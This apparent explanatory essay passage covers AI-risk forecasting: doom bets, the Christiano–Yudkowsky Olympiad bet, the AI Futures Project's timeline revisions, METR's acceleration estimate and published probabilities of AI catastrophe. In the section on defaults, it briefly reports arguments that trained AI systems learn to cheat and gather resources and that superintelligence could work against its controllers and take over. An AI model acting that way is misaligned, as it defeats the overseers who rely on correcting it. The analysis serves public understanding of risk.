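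A later bet on the same terms implies a higher probability of catastrophe, because interest has less time to build up. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. With just under four years to run and 3% interest, a pessimist would need to put the probability of the world ending by then at about 44% to break even. A pessimist who would otherwise have to borrow at 10% above inflation would break even at about 27%, because the bet also provides a cheap loan.

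Greg Colbourn accepted a prepayment of €10,000 in a bet about whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. The other bettor put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. The bet itself shows only that their beliefs lay on opposite sides of the probability implied by the odds. Two people at 60% and 20% might have agreed to similar terms. Colbourn wrote in the comments that he had accepted an earlier deadline than he wanted so that the bet would happen, and he also discussed its value as a signal to others. Publicity was therefore part of the reason he accepted the odds.

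Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to. But someone with a p(doom) of 50% still sees an even chance of having to repay the loan, possibly with ruinous interest. Lenders also limit what people can borrow, and many people who fear extinction would rather spend their remaining time trying to prevent it. If someone doesn't borrow, that is evidence that they aren't nearly certain of imminent doom, but it does little to show whether their probability is 5% or 50%.

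### The Olympiad bet

A bet on an earlier milestone avoids the problem of collecting, since both sides will probably be alive when it ends. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for such a bet in November 2021. They disagreed about whether AI progress would be smooth or come in sudden jumps, and they wanted a question on which those views led to different predictions. They chose whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records probabilities of under 8% for Christiano and over 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

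They staked reputation instead of money. Christiano proposed to award credit in bits, using the ratio of the two probabilities:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If no AI did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits, or about one-eighth of a bit.

This is the difference between their base-2 logarithmic scores. An observer who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one.

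In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Olympiad coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both systems failed only on problem 6, which was the hardest that year. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes, so Yudkowsky earned his bit.

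Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he expected to learn much less from the result about why he and Yudkowsky disagreed. The question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in proving theorems by computer, so it was a poor test of whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods for the task.

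Readers objected that even one bit was too much credit, because each man had spent only a few hours thinking about the question, and observers wanted to know whose model of the world was better. Christiano largely agreed. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% followed from their models, and that otherwise both models imply 12%. The gold medal is then 12.8% likely under Yudkowsky's model and 11.2% likely under Christiano's. An observer who began at 50% for each should move to 53% for Yudkowsky, rather than the 67% that a full bit would justify.

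How they chose the question also matters. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that his first reaction had been that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate that week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, but thought that a wish to be consistent had still kept it too low. Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he disagreed with most, which was likely to be one of Christiano's worst. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could lose credit too, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Christiano thought the choice of question was only part of the explanation, because public progress in AI mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

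The contest was a noisy test even of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. With slightly different problems, the same systems might have missed gold or shown much more ability. Christiano had warned in 2022 that an easy year could let a weaker system succeed.

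Separating the two models of the world would take many more bets like this one. If Yudkowsky's 16% were exactly right, he would gain 1 bit 16% of the time and lose 0.13 bits the rest of the time, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits per question. Moving an observer from even odds to 100:1 takes 6.6 bits, or about 130 independent questions like this one. About six questions would be enough if the two models gave 20% and 80%, but Christiano and Yudkowsky could not find any questions on which they disagreed that much.

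## How one team of AI forecasters adjusted its model's output

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its model outputs alongside the forecasts its authors settle on, and explains the differences. Most forecasters publish a single number, which makes it hard to check whether their adjustments helped. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier urged people to stop saying "outside view". His colleague Eli Lifland has written much of the group's work on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities.

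The team put its numerical forecasts in appendices separate from the scenario, which is neither a model output nor a considered forecast. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the team gave one part of the story, about the goals the AI systems adopt, a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### The model and its milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the version of the model that the team has used, with changes, since December 2025. The model starts from measurements by METR, a research nonprofit, of AI's coding time horizon, which is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The authors guess how long that horizon must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. They then estimate how much "effective compute" this would take, which combines the computing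 power used in training with the efficiency of the software. The model projects the growth of effective compute from the supply of chips and researchers and from AI's contribution to research. Once AI has automated coding, progress depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A computer runs the model many times with different inputs, and the resulting spread of dates is the model output. Some inputs come from data, but each author supplies the rest by judgement, so each has a separate model output.

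The team forecasts several milestones:

- A superhuman coder (SC) is as productive as a leading AI company would be if all its coders matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.
- An Automated Coder (AC) can replace the company's whole coding staff. This is a lower bar than SC.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has the research taste of the best human researcher and can do all of the company's AI research without people.
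- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human specialists at almost every cognitive task. The team uses this as its definition of AGI.
- A superintelligence (ASI) is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all such tasks.

Comparing forecast dates for two different milestones can make it look as if a forecaster changed their mind when they didn't. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says several newspapers made related mistakes. They compared the team's most likely year from 2025 with a date that the new model produced from median inputs. The most likely year can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. They also treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site was using Lifland's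 inputs.

### The superhuman coder forecasts of April 2025

The team's earlier model had two versions, and the one with later dates gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's considered median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Lifland chose a later date than the model's because the model might rest on confused reasoning or a poor framework, or leave something out, and because other methods tended to give later dates. Early versions of the model had still helped move his median for AGI from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, because they gave earlier dates than he expected.

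*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, examines the model and its code at length. One of its main targets is the assumption that time horizons grow superexponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings takes 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The curve then reaches tasks of any length within five years, whatever the time horizon is today.

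The team chose a superexponential curve because, if AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite, which an ordinary exponential never does. In the other version of the model, with every other input at its median, the choice of curve shifted the arrival of a superhuman coder by 20 months, from January 2027 under superexponential growth to September 2028 under exponential growth. Changing the numbers fed into a single curve would not have revealed this model uncertainty.

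Titotal advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid any that would backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replied that the team had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and used other evidence itself. The team called the alternative to modelling "vibes", and thought vibes plus a model were better than vibes alone. Lifland's date of 2030 supports the team's claim that it used other evidence, but it does not address objections to the model itself, and some readers will have seen only the model's date.

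When the team rebuilt its model, it acknowledged two errors in the old one. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. This didn't account for improvements getting harder to find. The code also had a bug that made it overestimate how much AI would help research early in the period before a superhuman coder arrived.

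With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth in both models, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from modeling a smaller effect of AI on research, which includes correcting both errors. New estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a limit on computing power for experiments each added about a year. The team said that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

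Lifland wrote that he was glad he had pushed the median he gave in 2025 later, and that 2030 now looked more right than December 2028. The rebuilt model suggests that he had not pushed it far enough. But he was checking one forecast against another, since no superhuman coder had been built yet and nobody could tell which date was better.

### Two responses to the same model

In December 2025, the new model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model did not represent separately. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He said he allowed less for unknown mistakes than before because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

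Doubt about a model tends to move a near forecast date later, even if the forecaster doesn't think modellers are biased towards early dates. Suppose a model gives an Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A forecaster thinks the model has an 80% chance of being sound, and that if it isn't, the chance of arrival by then is 20%. Ord's formula gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%, so the median moves past 2030. The chance without the model is usually lower because an arrival can be decades later than the model's date but only a few years earlier, so a vague forecast has most of its probability after that date.

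Lifland adjusted some forecasts towards faster progress. The model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up progress once AI had automated coding. He therefore put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%. In January 2026, his median for TED-AI was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He still thought unknown mistakes were a reason to expect slower progress at this stage, but he gave more weight to the omissions he could name.

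Kokotajlo had the opposite problem, because his intuition that an Automated Coder was less than five years away conflicted with the model's forecast. He thought his intuition was probably wrong, so he mostly followed the model, although he trusted it less on the speed of progress after that milestone. He still gave his intuition some weight because it had served him well for a decade. He was also nervous about relying on METR's trend, since nobody knew whether replacing programmers would require a time horizon of one month or a hundred years.

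He leaned towards later dates out of caution and towards earlier ones because of private information. He kept the model's median and widened the forecast in both directions, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. He added that he would update again in a few months and expected to move somewhat earlier. That expectation is hard to reconcile with keeping the median. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so a forecaster who expects to move in a particular direction has a reason to move now.

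### Revisions in April and August 2026

Both men moved their medians for an Automated Coder earlier in 2026:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April changes in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, because METR had revised its measurements and new AI models had continued the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential with a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the forecast date forward by about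 six months. Because his impression of one product was an input to the forecast, the forecasting model's new output was not independent of his intuition.

Some researchers at AI companies predicted automated AI research even sooner than the team did. The team counted these predictions as evidence but gave them little weight, since many other researchers expected automated AI research later.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying on time horizons alone to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers work. Each author weighted the three methods, and the model combined the results. They gave uplift the most weight because the level of uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer than the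 corresponding time horizon, although time horizons are easier to measure.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were twice as fast with AI, that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time was five months:

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because growth in the full model speeds up as AI takes on more of the work.

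Surveys of employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five because he was partly deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who both thought it was longer. Without that deference, the simple method gives November 2027, about six months earlier. His final median doesn't show this deference, so someone who pooled his forecast with Lifland's as if they were independent would count part of Lifland's opinion twice.

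All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate studies, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share much of the same model. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results before choosing, though Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift method.

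The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought his model output was too confident. He lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He did not give a formula, but Ord's formula would produce these numbers with a 20% chance that the model is wrong and fallbacks of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Several of the omissions he listed pointed towards faster progress, including AI spending that had outgrown the model's figures, but "unknown unknowns" pushed his median later.

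The authors also discovered that they had not all been forecasting the same thing. Some had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while the documentation implied that the forecasts accounted for a deliberate slowdown. From August, all the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. Even the authors' considered forecasts therefore leave out delays from regulation or a voluntary pause, which a reader would need to allow for when estimating when a milestone will actually arrive.

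### The surprise of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out less than three months later. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

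Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. (Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) In August, the team's most aggressive model distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The authors also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

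They reached the new SAR dates partly by keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate. Those runs had a median of February 2027. The dates were later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this implied slower growth than most runs that matched only the November figure had shown. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

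Filtering the runs is a correct use of Bayes' rule if the model's structure is right, but a result this unlikely also casts doubt on the structure. Suppose the authors had been 80% sure that the model was adequate, and the speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was adequate and a 20% chance if it was not. Their confidence in the model should then fall to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.040), or 44%. The 20% is a guess, as estimates of how likely the evidence would be if the model were wrong usually are.

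The forecasters considered both wrong inputs and wrong structure as explanations for the failure, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerned coding ability close to the level of an Automated Coder. The model may also have underestimated research taste, since in the typical surviving run AI's taste already matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. Kokotajlo made a further mistake outside the model when he judged, in December 2025, that benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly.

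### How strong was the new evidence?

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, and METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. If the total were 1.3 times, AI would have contributed a speed-up of only about 1.24 times, leaving much less that the old model could not account for.

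In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its report, calculated how much METR's central estimate implies researchers' labour must speed up. If software improvements alone doubled the pace of progress, they would have to come perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the figure to about ten because easy improvements run out. Anthropic staff reported a figure of about 12 in informal polls.

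The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, found such figures implausible. By his calculation, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. He thought extra computing power for experiments might explain about as much of the acceleration as AI did, since a company has good reason to give researchers more computing power when they become more productive. He also cited an OpenAI survey that implied AI made labour only about 1.3 times as fast. The researchers surveyed were comparing the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the result probably understates AI's total effect, and Tadepalli expected the true figure to be higher.

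His objection to the TED-AI forecast is stronger. METR measured progress in AI research at one company, which is weak evidence about whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon match experts in every other field. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, added that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the team's 2025 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a reason to doubt that benchmark gains carry over to messier work, though it does not directly contradict faster benchmark progress at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thought the updates went in the right direction, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

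### Which way do unknown errors point?

When Lifland adjusted the model's output in 2025, he assumed that correcting the mistakes he could not identify would, on balance, make its dates later. The errors the team found that year supported him, because fixing them did make the dates later. But the surprise of November 2026 pointed to earlier dates. If METR's central estimate is right, the rebuilt model was already too slow, and pushing its dates back further to allow for unknown mistakes made the forecast worse.

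Kokotajlo's decision to widen the forecast in both directions looks better in light of the surprise, since it left more room for rapid progress without requiring him to know which way the model was wrong. His deference to Greenblatt and Lifland looks worse, because it had lengthened his doubling time, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company researchers whose predictions the team had given little weight in April also look more accurate. But it is easy to identify the best advisers in hindsight, and in 2025 trusting the boldest insiders would have kept the team's dates too early, by its own later reckoning.

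These revisions amount to little more than one case, because the forecasters share a model, rely on much of the same evidence and adjust to one another's opinions, so their forecasts tend to be wrong together. The revisions show that a careful allowance for unknown errors can be smaller than the next revision and can move a forecast in the wrong direction. They cannot show how often that happens, or that other forecasters should stop moving their dates later.

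None of the milestones has a confirmed arrival date. Lifland's December 2025 adjustment will have moved his median closer to the actual date only if an Automated Coder arrives after about autumn 2031. Even then, a late arrival would be weak evidence for the adjustment if governments or companies had deliberately slowed AI down, because that delay would not have come from a mistake in the model.

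## Very high and very low probabilities of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity run from nearly 100% to zero. Scribner (2026) collected several for the news site Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, called any figure a wild guess but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" that AI will end humanity, according to Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). The estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

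### Estimates in late 2026

Many of the highest estimates are conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence made with anything like current methods. Their wording elsewhere is milder. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that both men helped write for MIRI, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" under the same condition. Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* calls extinction the most likely outcome, which would be true at 51% as well as at 99%.

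Soares has also given a probability that doesn't assume someone builds superintelligence. When an interviewer asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, he put the chance that "we don't have a decade" at more than 50%, as Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports. If he thinks superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and sees no other route to extinction, he must think there is at least a 53% chance that someone builds it within the decade.

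In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over the same danger. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that present models pose little risk, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Anthropic has not adopted the number. If Hubinger thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving within the decade, a 10% overall risk would imply about a 17% chance of it killing everyone if it arrived.

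His wording suggests a considered probability, but he did not explain how he reached it. The book's title is closer to the output of a model than to betting odds. The essay *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* responds to a pseudonymous blogger who had put the risk at 2.6% and called the book overconfident. It argues that the book defends the claim that everyone would die without trying to show that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. Soares told Exame that people should read the title as they would read "if our bus goes over that cliff, we'll die". He said that a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but that it is common sense to stop the bus before discussing the exact odds.

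Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is one of the few people to have given both an independent impression and a considered probability. Bensinger and colleagues quote him saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%. He said he did not usually give that number because other people thought the risk was lower, and that 10% to 20% took their opinions into account. He gave the lower range again in August 2026 and described such numbers as gut feelings. The next month he agreed that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

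The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asks more precisely how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It surveyed its panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall medians and introduces a dashboard of forecasts by AI models.

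| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

If progress could only be slow or rapid, the experts' 2% for 2050 would fit a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, though the medians of separate questions need not be exactly consistent. For a reader already convinced that progress will be rapid, the 5% is therefore the figure to compare with their own view.

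The AI row is the median of four models' forecasts from September 2026. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months earlier, an AI system had matched superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark, but on questions whose answers could be checked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to less ordinary questions. The models have also learned from what people write about AI risk, so averaging their 6% with the experts' 2% partly counts the same opinions twice.

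| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | "Doom" | Unclear | 99.99% | Unclear |
| Soares | Humans are gone | Ten years | Above 50% | Probably considered |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | Unclear | About 20% | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | Unclear | 10% to 25% | Unclear |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% | Probably considered |
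| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Ten years | About 10% | Considered |
| AI models | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% | Median of four forecasts |
| Expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2050 | 2% | Median of considered views |
| Huang | AI ends humanity | None | 0% | Unclear |

If AI killed everyone, it would also have killed more than 10% of people, so Hubinger's figure commits him to a probability of at least 10% on the panel's question for 2050, five times the experts' median. The panel's 2% implies only that its estimate for extinction should be no higher. The event a forecast refers to can also change in retelling. Scribner describes Amodei's figure as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute describes his 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades.

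Probabilities are much higher when the definition of catastrophe includes less severe events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study that defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The study's 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030. The Institute's panel gave a 0.3% chance of an event that would kill more than 800 million people, but a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

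### Correcting both ends

Ord's formula applies to confident pessimists and confident sceptics alike. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that makes catastrophe 99% likely if someone builds superintelligence. The pessimist gives the argument a 90% chance of being sound and thinks the risk would be 20% if it is not. The considered probability is

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 20% = 89.1% + 2.0% = 91.1%

A sceptic's argument puts the risk at 0.1%. The sceptic sees a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and thinks the risk would be 10% in that case, which gives

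0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5% ≈ 0.6%

The correction multiplies the pessimist's chance of survival by about nine and the sceptic's chance of catastrophe by about six, but the two are still 90 points apart, almost as far as before. If they gave their arguments the same chance of being sound and agreed on the fallback, the gap would shrink in proportion to that chance. To come within ten points of each other, they would each have to give their own argument only about a one-in-ten chance of being sound.

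The most extreme estimates are justified only if the arguments behind them are very unlikely to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that would make doom certain if it were right, and would put the risk at 20% if it were wrong. To support an estimate of 99.99%, the argument's chance of being wrong must be below 1 in 8,000. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but would put it at 10% if their argument were wrong, needs a chance of error below 1 in 100,000. People who felt that sure of their answers to trivia questions were wrong far more often than this, and nobody has a record of correct predictions about superintelligence that would justify treating their certainty as more reliable.

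Hinton's 10% to 20% already allows for other people's lower estimates, so lowering it again because many experts disagree with him would count their disagreement twice. The fallback estimate must refer to the same event as the argument. The pessimist's 91% is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, so the possibility that nobody builds it doesn't lower that figure. It does lower the chance that superintelligence kills everyone within a decade, which is about 46% if superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by then.

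### Is catastrophe or survival the default?

The two examples used different fallbacks, and the two sides of the debate tend to disagree about what the fallback should be. The table changes the fallback while holding each person's confidence in their argument fixed.

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Pessimist's considered probability | Sceptic's considered probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.3% | 0.2% |
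| 20% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 97.1% | 4.1% |

The pessimist's probability changes by eight percentage points, while the sceptic's grows about twentyfold. A sceptic with 5% doubt who accepts that catastrophe is the default can't hold a considered probability of 0.2%.

Critics often tell pessimists that the future is hard to predict, so they should lower their estimates. Defenders of high estimates answer that this depends on the kind of task. Engineers have built thousands of bridges, so someone who knows only that engineers designed a new bridge should expect it to stand. Someone who knows equally little about a new rocket should expect its first launch to fail, because many things have to go right and the designers have never tested them together. They should also expect a computer system to fail when skilled opponents attack it. The defenders say superintelligence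 resembles both the rocket and the computer system, since it would be new and might work against the people trying to control it. They ask optimists for a specific reason to expect success, such as evidence that governments could agree not to build it for several decades.

Bensinger and colleagues give MIRI's reasons for its high estimate of the chance of catastrophe. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. Soares explained to Exame that companies train AI systems on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and the systems pick up whatever behaviour helps, including cheating and gathering resources. A much more capable system could compete with people for resources and win without hating them. He thinks that today's systems are safe because an attempt to destroy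 humanity would fail, and that people will get no second chance once a system could succeed.

Sceptics reply that the comparison with a rocket assumes the point in dispute. Superintelligence is like a computer system under attack only if it makes long-term plans, sticks to goals of its own and can defeat the people who oppose it. Someone who doubts the pessimist's argument usually doubts one of those claims. One sceptic compared the debate to worrying about a bomb made from a chemical that nobody has produced. Showing that the bomb would be hard to defuse doesn't answer doubts about whether anyone can make the chemical or whether it would explode. Current AI systems reason largely in ordinary language, and developers can correct many of their failures before building the next system. Pessimists respond that people quickly turned chatbots into agents that pursue goals, so AI can end up with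 goals even if it doesn't start with them.

Both sides also use analogies from nature. Humans have wiped out species without hating them, by farming or building dams, but they have not driven most species extinct. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training an AI system to evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced people who use contraception. In the discussion of *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, one reader objected that this comparison is not decisive unless the book addresses the differences between evolution and AI training. Another replied that the book's online appendices do so.

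The sceptics are right that a forecaster can't simply reuse the pessimist's premises after assuming that one of them is false. But the pessimists are right that the fallback doesn't have to be low, because an argument can fail without its conclusion failing. The disagreement is easier to handle if the forecaster lists the ways the argument could be wrong, as the analyst did for her vote count. The pessimist's 10% doubt might divide like this:

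| How the argument is wrong | Chance of this | Risk in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do not pursue lasting goals of their own | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Developers find their goals easy to shape | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Something nobody has thought of | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| All failures | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |

Here the pessimist treats catastrophe as the default only in the last row, and still gets a fallback of 20%. A sceptic can now object to the 80% or say that the first row deserves more than 5%. Objecting to particular numbers is more useful than telling the pessimist to be humble.

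The Institute's panel divided in a similar way over whether people would have time to react. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some expected a smaller disaster to prompt protective laws before a larger one could kill 10% of humanity. Such warnings would make AI more like bridge building, where people can learn from failures, whereas Soares's argument depends on there being no second chance after the first serious failure.

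### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Researchers have studied whether debate can bring the two sides together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.

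*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for risks of every kind. The median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The threshold for a catastrophe was the same as in the 2026 survey, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. For AI the gap was wider:

| AI-caused event | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
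|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
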